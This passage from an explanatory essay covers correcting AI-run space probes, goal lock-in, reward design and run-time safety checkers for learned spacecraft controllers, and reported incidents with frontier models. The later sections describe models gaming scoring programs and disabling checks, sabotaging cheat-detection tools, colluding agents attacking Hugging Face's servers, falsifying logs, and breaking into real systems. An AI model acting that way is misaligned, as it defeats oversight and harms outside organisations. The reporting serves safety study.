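The middle column of the table applies this to a correction sent ten years after launch to a probe that keeps going. The last column gives the latest time the makers could send a correction that would reach a probe before the probe arrived at Proxima Centauri, 4.24 light years away. All times are by clocks on Earth.

| Probe's speed (share of light speed) | Correction sent after 10 years catches it | Deadline for a probe to Proxima Centauri |
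|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 years after launch | 38 years after launch |
| 50% | 20 years | 4.2 years |
| 80% | 50 years | 1.1 years |
| 99% | 1,000 years | 16 days |

The deadline grows with distance. It is roughly 25,000 years for a probe sent at 99% of light speed to the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away. The formula fails for very remote galaxies, because the universe is expanding and a signal that leaves too late never arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group fleeing a dominant civilisation could exploit this by leaving so fast that nobody could catch it after noticing which way it had gone.

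A late correction can still reach whatever a probe has built, but there will be much more to correct. If the probe travelled to Proxima Centauri at 99% of light speed and its industry doubled every year after arrival, that industry would be about a thousand times its original size by the time a message sent ten years after launch reached it.

Early missions would probably be slower, which would leave more options. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone expects that later, faster spacecraft could overtake a mission launched in the next few decades. For example, a probe travelling at 5% of light speed would take 85 years to reach Proxima Centauri. A second spacecraft launched 30 years later at 50% of light speed would catch it in a little over three years, less than halfway to the star.

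Even if a correction arrives in time, the probe must accept it. This requires a working receiver, a way to tell genuine messages from forgeries, and an objective under which being given a new one does not count as a loss. William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes small spacecraft that carry an AI and tiny robots to other stars, where they build an industrial base and a radio telescope array to receive further instructions. The array would allow correction only if the AI running it obeyed those instructions, or if something else at the site, such as an AI guardian carried on the same probe, could make it obey.

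Designers also have good reasons to make a probe independent. Hein and Baxter note that today's spacecraft generally stop and wait for orders when they encounter something unexpected. A probe arriving at Alpha Centauri would wait years for a reply, so it would have to steer itself into orbit around one star of a pair, release smaller probes and handle breakdowns on its own. Hein and Baxter also argue that software trained only on conditions in the Solar System would earn almost no reward in an environment unlike it. A successful probe would therefore have to keep learning after it left, and its goals might change as it learned.

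### Goals that drift and goals that last

Goals can also change through copying. Suppose each time a probe copies itself, there is a 1% chance that the copy has a different goal. After *n* generations of copying, the share of lineages that still have the original goal is 0.99ⁿ. That is 37% after 100 generations and about one in 23,000 after 1,000.

The number of successive copies depends on the route. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, settlers spread in short hops over many generations, and their culture evolves towards rapid expansion with no concern for what they leave behind. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, probes fly directly to their targets, so the most distant colony could be as few as two copying steps from home. With a 1% error rate per step, 98% of lineages would be intact after two steps.

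Where copying does introduce changes, competition could favour some of them over others. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a defence of settlement against the philosopher Phil Torres, compares a machine that maximises paperclips with one that maximises spaceships. It argues that, from an equal start, the spaceship builder would win any conflict and leave more descendants, so pointless goals should die out. But a colony that spends its resources on the welfare of its inhabitants could lose to the spaceship builder in the same way. The paperclip maker might not lose, since by the instrumental convergence argument it too would have reason to build spaceships first.

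Engineers could prevent most copying errors fairly easily. The simplest method described in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) is to store the same information several times and go by the majority. If a probe carries three copies of its goal, each with an independent 1% chance of error, two or more are wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If each new probe's goal were restored by majority vote, the
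goal would have about a 97% chance of surviving 100 rounds of copying intact. With five stored copies, the chance would be 99.9%. The method fails if one event, such as a meteor strike, damages every copy at once, so *AGI and Lock-in* also suggests keeping copies in many places.

But these safeguards would preserve a wrong goal as well as a right one. A probe whose score led it to stockpile fuel instead of building habitats would pass that score on, unchanged, to every descendant. If one descendant developed a better goal, the majority vote would remove the change as though it were damage. A perfectly reliable fleet would have the same wrong goal everywhere, whereas an unreliable one would develop many different goals, and people might be able to bargain with some of its members.

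An AI system that stores its goal exactly may still come to act on it differently over time. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the system has to learn about the world, and that its goal may not be separate from the rest of its thinking. The concepts in the goal can also shift. A probe instructed to prepare planets for people might have to decide, thousands of years later, whether its makers' much-altered descendants still counted as people. An institution could respond by running an unchanged copy of the original AI to judge difficult cases, by having copies with different experiences vote, or by avoiding whole areas of thought that might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to.

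Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, because a society that stopped developing could stay stable that long. They think it is also more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years if no alien civilisation interferes, though they say the arguments robustly support a probability of only about 20% or more. These estimates concern only whether such a society could be built. They also assume that people have learned to align AI of roughly human ability, and the paper does not discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after misaligned AI had taken over.

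A misaligned system could also preserve its goal by copying itself exactly. Designing more capable successors would be harder, because the system would have to make sure that they shared its goal. A wrong goal would therefore probably last longest in a fleet of identical copies that never tried to improve themselves, though such a fleet would be less able to deal with surprises or rivals.

### Permanence without a fixed plan

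A future can become very hard to change even if nobody designs it to be permanent. Finnveden and colleagues consider a feature of the future locked in once the range of likely long-run outcomes has become much narrower than before. This definition covers a ruler who could change course but never will. It also covers many groups that set off in different directions and can no longer coordinate, even though no single set of values has won.

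MacAskill prefers the term *persistent path-dependence* for effects that could easily have failed to occur, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change how good we should expect the far future to be. He answers the objection that the effects of present actions fade over time. He accepts that societies have always changed, but compares them to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably before it settles into one slot. Death, new technology and foreign rivals have driven much of the change so far, and advanced AI could remove all three.

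One of his mechanisms depends on star systems being much easier to defend than to conquer. If they are, whoever arrives first, including a misaligned AI, can keep a system indefinitely, and the pattern of early settlement becomes the permanent distribution of power. Whether defence would have the advantage is uncertain. There is no evidence from an actual case, and Stone has argued both sides. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone expects attackers to win, because a self-replicating probe could study a system's defences and redesign itself to beat them. Elsewhere, Stone estimates that a star system with its own Dyson swarm could hold off an attacker while using only a fifth as much energy.

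MacAskill also describes how temporary power could become permanent. A world government that could be fairly sure of ruling for 10 years might use them to secure another 20, and use those to secure 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". A misaligned AI could follow the same path even if its hold on a settlement could be broken at first, as long as it had enough time to strengthen that hold. This is a reason to correct small failures early, while the AI's hold is still weak.

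### Would other settlements be a refuge?

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that settling other planets would do much to protect people from a misaligned AI they could not recall. He considers the risk from unaligned AI almost completely correlated across planets, meaning that if it affects one, it will probably affect all. Suppose there are ten settlements and each has a 20% chance of surviving. The chance that at least one survives is 89% if their fates are independent, but only 20% if they all survive or fail together.

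In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall argues that the risks to different settlements are less correlated than Ord thinks. Misaligned AI can travel as information only if somebody receives it. Some groups would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or to preserve humanity, and many of them would refuse contact. Humanity could have a long future even if only a minority of these settlements lasted.

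This deals with software sent by radio but not with machines sent by rocket. One reader replied to Rendall that an automated killer probe is far easier to send over long distances than a human colony. Another noted that present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall answers that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, and that they would have time to prepare. But the AI may not need a strange motive, since wanting the settlement's resources could be enough, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model.

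Rendall's point about distance is stronger for settlements around other stars. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* treats communication delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System as trivial, and compares delays of years or decades between nearby stars to those in ancient empires. It uses this to argue that a colony on Mars would not drift apart from Earth and go to war with it. However, a refuge close enough to stay in touch could also be attacked.

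A settlement would also be a fragile place to hide. People on Mars could not survive without advanced technology, and for a long time they would probably depend on Earth for manufactured parts. They would need software to run their air and power. If it came from the same developer as the software that failed on Earth, it might have the same fault, even if the settlement received no messages from Earth.

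The astronomer Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, is more hopeful about settlements. He argues that if AI destroyed one settlement, the others might survive and learn from the failure, and that remote outposts could be used to test advanced AI in isolation. But he doubts that they will exist in time, because he thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while self-sustaining settlements may take many decades or even centuries.

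Spreading out could also add to the danger. Stone agrees that it protects against disasters limited to one planet, such as volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and nuclear war. But every independent settlement is also another place where somebody could create a hostile superintelligence or a destructive self-replicating machine. If each settlement had a one-in-a-million chance per century of releasing something that could destroy all the others, the total risk per century would be one in 100,000 with ten independent settlements and 63% with a million. This assumes that attackers have the advantage. If settlements could defend themselves, a mistake at one would usually harm only that one. A handful of settlements would therefore be useful against local accidents, but they would need strong defences as well as distance to survive a capable AI that wanted their resources.

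### What the silent sky can tell us

Other civilisations may have faced the same problem before us, so the lack of any sign of them might be evidence about how it ends. Garrett suggests that AI is a *Great Filter*, a barrier that stops nearly all civilisations from spreading. In his account, advanced AI destroys civilisations before they can live on several planets, either through wars fought with AI weapons or because a superintelligence no longer needs its makers. He infers that a technical civilisation typically lasts only 100 to 200 years.

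Garrett then uses the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy are sending out radio signals. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions that acquire suitable planets, life, intelligence and technology, and by a civilisation's lifetime *L* in years. With optimistic values for the fractions, he gets about 0.01 × *L* civilisations. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two in the whole galaxy, and present surveys would probably miss them.

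That agrees with what astronomers observe, but so do many other combinations of values. Garrett assumes a one-in-ten chance that a suitable planet develops life, then intelligence, then technology, and notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the chance were one in a million, the galaxy would contain an average of 0.1 civilisations at any time, even if each lasted a million years, so AI would not be needed to explain the silent sky.

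Another problem with the mechanism is that a superintelligence that destroyed its makers would still exist afterwards. MacAskill expects that an AI that had disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. Garrett himself says that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy, and that astronomers see no sign of them. He concludes that the filter must stop them too. A nuclear war started by AI weapons might destroy the machines along with the people, but a superintelligence that killed its makers with a virus, another of his examples, would leave the machines intact. The absence of visible machine civilisations is therefore poor evidence for the kind of misaligned AI that survives and expands.

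Armstrong and Sandberg's work makes it even harder to argue that AI is the filter. They estimate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. If each of those galaxies had produced just one technical civilisation by then, AI would have had to stop practically every one before it launched any probes. They also think that the gap between acquiring dangerous technology and launching probes could be as short as a few decades, and that some civilisations would probably settle their own planetary systems before developing the riskiest technologies.

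A surviving AI might not be visible. Armstrong and Sandberg note that we would be unlikely to notice a single Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy, and that small probes would give off a detectable signal only briefly, while they slowed down. They also consider whether an early civilisation filled our region with quiet probes whose programming was set by one decision-maker and can no longer be changed. The probes' goal would then be locked in across the region, though the sky could still look empty from Earth.

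Fast expansion would also give very little warning, because the machines would travel almost as fast as the light from their launch. If machines set out from a million light years away at 99% of light speed, they would arrive only about 10,000 years after that light. An empty sky is therefore much better evidence against old or slow expansions than against recent, fast ones.

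## Experiments with learned spacecraft controllers

Engineers who train software to fly a spacecraft must specify its goal as a list of numerical rewards, and can then observe the behavior those rewards produce. Nearly all of this work uses simulators and small neural networks that do a single job.

### Learning to dock

Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, describe two training environments from work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In one, a 12-kilogram spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from a second craft and must dock with it. Every second, a neural network receives the spacecraft's position and speed and sets its thrusters. Docking means coming within 10 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and a faster arrival counts as a crash. Each attempt, or *episode*, ends when the spacecraft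 docks, crashes, strays more than 800 metres away or uses up its 2,000 seconds.

At first the network fires the thrusters more or less at random, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it over five million steps of practice. The reward has six terms.

| Term | Value | Behaviour it should produce or prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Positive for moving closer, negative for moving away | Guides the craft before it has ever docked |
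| Fuel | −0.01 per metre per second of velocity change | Prevents needless thrusting |
| Speed limit | −0.01 each second per metre per second over the limit | Slows the craft as it gets closer |
| Time | −0.01 each second | Prevents hovering |
| Success | +1 | Makes the craft complete the docking |
| Crash | −1 | Prevents fast arrivals |

The sizes of these terms matter as much as which terms are included, because a penalty can be present and still be too weak. The speed limit falls from about 0.49 metres per second at 150 metres to 0.2 at the docking point. On a straight approach from 150 metres, a craft that obeys the limit takes about 430 seconds and loses 4.3 points for time. A craft with one-newton thrusters could instead accelerate for the first half of the distance and brake for the second, arriving in 82 seconds. It would lose 0.8 points for time, 1.1 for speeding and less than 0.1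 for fuel. Both craft dock and earn the same rewards for progress and success, so if every second counts equally, the craft that ignores the speed limit scores about two points more. These scores are calculated from the published values and do not show what trained agents did.

A fuel penalty has the opposite danger, that a craft could learn to do nothing because that burns no fuel. In the laboratory's other environment, where the craft flies around a target to inspect it, the fuel penalty therefore starts very small. It rises only while agents inspect more than 90% of the target on average, and falls again if they inspect less than 80%.

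### Adding terms to close gaps

Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, trained a craft that controls both its rotation and its movement. It has to inspect points on a sphere ten metres in radius, and a point counts only if the Sun is shining on it. The reward has nine terms. The craft earns a total of up to 1 for the points it inspects, plus small amounts for aiming its sensor at the target and for staying in the episode. Using fuel and turning effort lowers the reward, and the craft loses 1 if it crashes, strays too far or runs out of power.

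The ninth term applies when the inspection is finished. The simulator works out where the craft would drift over the next two days with its thrusters off. The craft gains a point if it would miss the target and loses one if it would hit. Without this term, a craft could finish the inspection on a collision course without losing points, because the episode ends when the inspection does.

Agents that had not yet learned to earn reward by inspecting could fly out of bounds, which ended the episode and spared them further penalties for using fuel. Leaving already carried a one-point penalty, but Dunlap and colleagues found that a small reward at every step for the first 3,000 seconds seemed to discourage it better early in training. In the docking task, by contrast, taking longer reduces the reward.

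Oestreich, Linares and Gondhalekar (2020), in *Autonomous Six-Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Docking Maneuvers via Reinforcement Learning*, warn that if a collision ends the episode, an agent may learn to crash as quickly as possible to avoid other penalties. They let the episode continue after a collision and penalised every second the craft spent inside its target's boundary. Their controller docked successfully in all 1,000 tests of a simulated Apollo manoeuvre. The Air Force docking environment ends the episode at a crash. There, an agent loses 20 points for waiting the full 2,000 seconds and one point for crashing, so an agent that had not learned to dock would score higher by crashing at once.

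Few cases of specification gaming have been recorded in spacecraft simulators. The out-of-bounds flights did happen, though Dunlap and colleagues give them only a couple of sentences, while the fast crash is a warning about what could happen. There may be few recorded cases partly because researchers publish the reward function that worked. For example, Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs used reward functions for both of their tasks that earlier designers had found to produce the desired behaviour, and did not study other versions.

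### Run-time assurance

Engineers can also leave some requirements out of the reward and enforce them separately. *Run-time assurance* is a separate checker that replaces a controller's unsafe commands with safe ones during operation. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, describe the laboratory's version, which works as follows:

1. Sensors measure the craft's state, such as its position, speed, temperature and battery charge.
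2. The neural network proposes a command.
3. The checker uses the equations of motion to test whether the command would keep the craft within a set of safe states.
4. If it would, the checker passes the command on unchanged. If not, the checker sends the thrusters a safe command instead.

A state is safe only if the craft can stay safe from then on. A craft 40 metres from a collision may already be moving too fast to stop. If it can brake at *a* metres per second squared and has *s* metres left, its closing speed must be no more than √(2*as*). With braking of 0.08 metres per second squared, the limit at 40 metres is about 2.5 metres per second, and the checker has to step in before the craft exceeds it.

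One kind of checker switches to a simpler backup controller when it finds an unsafe command. Another calculates the smallest change that would make the command safe. Hobbs and colleagues compare both with the "safe mode" of ordinary spacecraft, in which a craft with a fault charges its batteries and tries to contact the ground. The newer checkers are meant to keep the craft working on its mission.

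Dunlap and colleagues used the second kind for the inspection task. Agents that trained and flew without it broke at least one safety limit 4.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for agents that trained and flew with it. Most of the violations without the checker were of a speed limit, for which the nine-term reward has no term. The speed limit is a small example of the neglected attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Agents with the checker used about 46% more fuel and took nearly four minutes longer. The violations with the checker occurred when limits conflicted and it relaxed a less important one, but it never relaxed the rule against collisions.

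A checker of this kind enforces only the limits someone has written down. It would stop the Mars orbiter from pointing its camera at the Sun, but would let it photograph empty plains for years, because each of those commands is safe.

### When a controller relies on its checker

An agent that trains with a checker may never learn to be safe without one. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by training 880 agents in 88 configurations, with ten random starting points for each. The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The configurations covered two learning algorithms and four kinds of checker. Some agents trained with no checker, some with a checker that intervened without penalty, and some with a checker that reduced their reward each time it intervened.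 After training, the researchers tested each agent 100 times with the checker on and 100 times with it off.

The table shows docking results for one learning algorithm and two checkers that switch to a backup controller. One checker simulates the craft's future path to decide whether a command is safe, and the other compares the craft's state with limits that engineers worked out in advance.

| Task and checker | Cost per intervention | Success, checker on | Success, checker off |
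|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, simulated path | None | 92% | 34% |
| 2D, simulated path | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D, simulated path | None | 50% | 44% |
| 3D, simulated path | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D, limits set in advance | None | 85% | 83% |
| 2D, limits set in advance | Yes | 88% | 89% |

The first row shows reliance on the checker most clearly, with success falling by almost two-thirds once it is off. With the checker off, the agents in the fifth row broke a safety limit in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode. Agents that had been penalized for each intervention broke one in about 1 step out of 703. An operator who looked only at whether the craft docked would have rated the two groups almost equally.

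A likely explanation is that when the checker corrects a dangerous command without a penalty, the agent receives the same reward as for a safe one, so it doesn't learn to prefer the safe command. Penalizing each intervention restores the difference in reward. In the same two-dimensional task, agents trained without a checker but penalized for breaking the limits also learned to keep to them, with about one violation per episode, so the penalty contributed more than the checker to learning safe flight.

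The study found that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the checker, that the outcome varies with the random starting point, and that penalising interventions makes dependence less likely without ruling it out. The agents in the second row of the table, for example, were penalised for interventions and still did much worse without the checker. On the pendulum, agents trained with the same algorithm and the path-simulating checker did equally well with or without it. Hobbs and colleagues summarise the result more strongly, saying that agents will come to depend on the checker in riskier states unless the reward reinforces safe behaviour, for instance by penalising interventions.

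Checkers can also improve training. In *Learning When to Act*, a 2026 study of simulated pendulums, cart-poles and quadrotors, removing both the checker and its penalty made the controllers perform worse, though removing them together does not show which mattered more. A controller can come to rely on its checker, as people can on automation, but the controller's reliance is easy to measure in a simulator. This is a reason to test a distant spacecraft's controller with its checker off before launch.

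### Proving what a small network will do

A thousand successful tests still leave most starting positions untried, whereas formal verification tries to prove a property for every state in a given region. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) applies it to two-dimensional docking. Small networks learned to dock fairly easily, but safety was harder to achieve and remained unreliable even in large networks. Docking took at least 50 steps on average, too many for a verifier to check every possible path from start to finish.

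The researchers instead trained a second network as a certificate. Roughly, it assigns each state a number that must fall as the craft approaches its goal and must stay above a threshold in unsafe states. If a verifier can prove that the number always meets these conditions, the craft must reach its goal safely, so nobody has to trace each path. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) describes another method, which proves that from any state in the region the craft will eventually move closer to its target. A proof that the distance shrinks at every step would fail, because the craft sometimes moves away first.

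According to Hobbs and colleagues, this line of work proved that a docking network would always dock from anywhere in a bounded region and would never arrive too fast. They call it state of the art but say it is limited to systems with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple motion. The controller in the certificate study had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, while the inspection controller had two layers of 256. Such a proof also covers only the chosen property and the equations used to model the craft, which no longer describe it if a real thruster sticks.

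### Language models as pilots

A language model can receive its goal in words, without a reward function for the task. *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares, 2025) describes language-model agents entered in a contest based on a spaceflight video game with fairly realistic orbits. In the paper's main task, one craft chases another that tries to escape. Software turned the positions and speeds into text, and the model replied with directions for the thrusters. The agents came second in both editions of the contest.

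GPT-3.5's performance depended heavily on the prompt. With a basic prompt, it failed to issue a valid command in more than a third of runs, and its average closest approach was between 269 and 330 metres, depending on the scenario. When the prompt included a worked example and asked for step-by-step reasoning, these failures stopped and the averages fell to between 15 and 22 metres. Another version of the prompt mistakenly included a hint to accelerate towards the target, and the model only accelerated and overshot. The model was following a bad instruction rather than exploiting a score, but the hint left out braking much as a poor reward leaves out something people want.

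After the contest, the team trained a small open model, LLaMA-3-8B, on 50 recorded flights by a simple autopilot. The trained model came within 30 metres on average, compared with 36 for the autopilot and 6 for a human player. Both language models are several generations old, so these distances are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

### From simulation to orbit

A controller that works in a simulator may fail on a real spacecraft because the hardware never quite matches the model. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) report what they describe as the first successful test in orbit of an AI-based controller for the direction a satellite faces. They tested it on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that the University of Würzburg developed with the Technical University of Berlin. The controller, a neural network, learned entirely on the ground. It earned the most reward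 when the simulated satellite was within about one degree of its target direction, and lost reward when the satellite turned away or spun fast. To prepare the controller for differences between the simulator and the real satellite, the team varied the simulated satellite's mass distribution and orbit, and later added sensor noise and other disturbances.

On 30 October 2025 the controller turned the real satellite to within one degree of its target on all three axes in 114 seconds. Shortly before the test, the team had cut the permitted speed of the wheels that turn the satellite to less than a tenth of the simulated maximum, and software clipped any command that exceeded the new limit. A separate "Safety Cage" would switch the controller off if the satellite rotated faster than 20 degrees per second. Training had included neither limit, so nothing had taught the network to stay below that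 rate on larger turns. The team then trained it further with the new limits included.

*Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the learned controller met the one-degree standard in all seven repeated trials, while the satellite's ordinary controller met it in three. But Djebko and colleagues say that the ordinary controller's designers had not aimed for high performance, because the original mission needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees. The measurements came only from gyroscopes, so they show how well the satellite turned relative to its starting orientation, but not whether it could determine where in the sky it was pointing.

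Such flight evidence is still scarce. The review describes one other demonstration in orbit, on Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station. An earlier European experiment on the satellite OPS-SAT tested software and wheel commands, but the learned controller never steered the satellite using feedback from its sensors.

### From narrow controllers to broad goals

Simulators work well for finding errors in a narrow controller's objective, because engineers can change one reward term, repeat the training with ten random starting points and count the violations. The results confirm that a gap in the reward can produce unwanted behaviour even in a small network with no understanding of its task, and that engineers can often close the gap once they have seen it. The InnoCube test also showed that a learned skill can transfer from simulation to real hardware, at least for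 one short manoeuvre under close limits.

The same simplicity makes these controllers poor evidence about systems with broad goals. A docking network receives a few numbers for position and speed and returns thruster settings. Its simulated world contains no engineers, no replacement software and no way to tamper with the checker, so the network could not resist correction whatever its reward. Turner and Tadepalli's point about the weak game-playing algorithm applies here too.

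The safety methods that work for docking would also be harder to apply to a system with broad goals. A checker needs equations that reliably predict what happens next and a list of limits to enforce. Engineers can write both for two spacecraft 100 metres apart. For a system that runs a settlement, they would need equations that predict how people respond to its decisions, and limits that cover everything the residents would refuse to give up.

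## Tests and incidents with general-purpose AI systems

General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude can read instructions, write software, use the internet and discuss what their users probably want. Any transformative AI in space would probably be developed from models like these, one of which has already planned drives for a Mars rover. An *agent* is a model that works through a long task by itself using software tools. Unlike a docking network, an agent can tamper with the software that scores or restrains it.

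### Cheating on programming tasks

In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, gave recent models programming and AI research tasks with automatic scoring. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how some of them raised their scores without doing the work. In one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make a calculation run faster. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and disabled the step that would have measured the true running time.

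The rate of cheating depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs across one large set of tasks. In a second set it was more than 43 times as common overall, and it occurred in every run of one task. The tasks in the second set may have been harder, and the model could read the whole scoring program. An average rate from one set of tasks would therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves on a new job.

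o3 often understood that it was cheating. After it had planned one of its cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes. METR also tried changing the instructions for one task, with 20 runs for each version. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, o3 cheated in 80% of runs with the original wording and in 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. That is a difference of three runs, which could be chance, but the request clearly did not stop the cheating. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that the model could probably tell this setting was contrived.

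These results support the reply that understanding what people want does not guarantee acting on it. People who attempted the same tasks earned money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. However, they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in models from several developers. Its tests were hacking exercises in which a model had to find a hidden string of characters while keeping to stated rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to break the rules in some runs. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods also matter. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their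 written reasoning often did not mention it. In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. This set off a security alert, but AISI found no damage.

METR warns that penalising a model whenever a second model catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the second model cannot detect. It prefers to use each detected case to fix the scoring program so that the same trick no longer works. Engineers can do this repeatedly before launch, but a system that keeps learning on an asteroid could find flaws in its scoring program that nobody on Earth had seen.

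### From cheating to wider misalignment

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tests also misbehaves in other ways. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments from Claude's development. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so. When the researchers asked it to help build software for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken that software in 12% of runs.

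Ordinary safety training, which used conversations, only partly solved the problem. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned on longer tasks with tools. A settlement that tested its life-support system only by talking to it could miss this kind of fault.

Preventing the cheating worked, and so did safety training that covered a wider range of situations. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting also worked. The model kept cheating, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared, apparently because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with breaking rules in general. If launch software skipped inspections to improve its score, this remedy might prevent sabotage, but the software would still skip inspections.

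The experiment shows that the spread can happen in a model that researchers had taught to cheat. Other researchers have found that training a model on minor cheats can lead to new kinds of cheating and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. The evidence from models in ordinary use is less direct. In September 2026 Anthropic searched its training records for the source of one fault, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing a task. It found examples during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single cause. More alignment training reduced the fault. This supports broader safety training as a remedy, but it does not show how much of the misalignment in released models comes from cheating.

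### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what software can reach, and had to break into a target program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string. Some exercises were unintentionally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, describe what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

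Agents given impossible exercises started looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another in a shared service for installing software, and used it as a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. According to Greenblatt's summary, within four hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden string for any exercise.

That would have earned them a passing score, because OpenAI's scoring program did not check how an agent had obtained the string. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected such a check, so they spent days trying to make a stolen answer look legitimate. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents for experiments that were likely to ruin the recruits' own exercises, and chose recruits with little budget left.

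On 10 July one agent found login details exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for records of earlier ExploitGym runs to help them understand the scoring program. About 700 of the agents joined an attack that let them run commands on the company's servers.

Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how to fool the scoring program, and less to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected the results to be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part.

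The incident partly supports the instrumental convergence thesis. Agents given different exercises all gathered credentials, tools and access to servers, because these would help with almost any of them. But all the exercises were about hacking and had the same kind of score, so the incident is weak evidence about agents with very different goals.

Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. These cases occurred in small, obvious tests, and the deception was aimed at the scoring program and only rarely at people. But this method could also mislead human investigators, who worked from the same records. The records a distant spacecraft sends home may be the only evidence of what it has done.

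OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, agreed the questions in advance and could remove confidential details. The investigators could not run the internal model responsible for most of the attack. They had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Their findings describe how the agents reasoned during one week, but do not show how training produced this behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

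### Claude on real outside systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. By September it had found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. The model published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to access a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

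Anthropic tested whether that belief explained the model's actions by restarting it from points in the middle of the run and changing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise them as coming from a real system.

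Two other models reached similar results by different reasoning. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete copy. It stopped when it discovered the mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack because the company's name matched the fictional target's. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

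Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, but later withdrew that account because it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now attributes them to biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a readiness to continue a task even when this could cause harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to avoid oversight.

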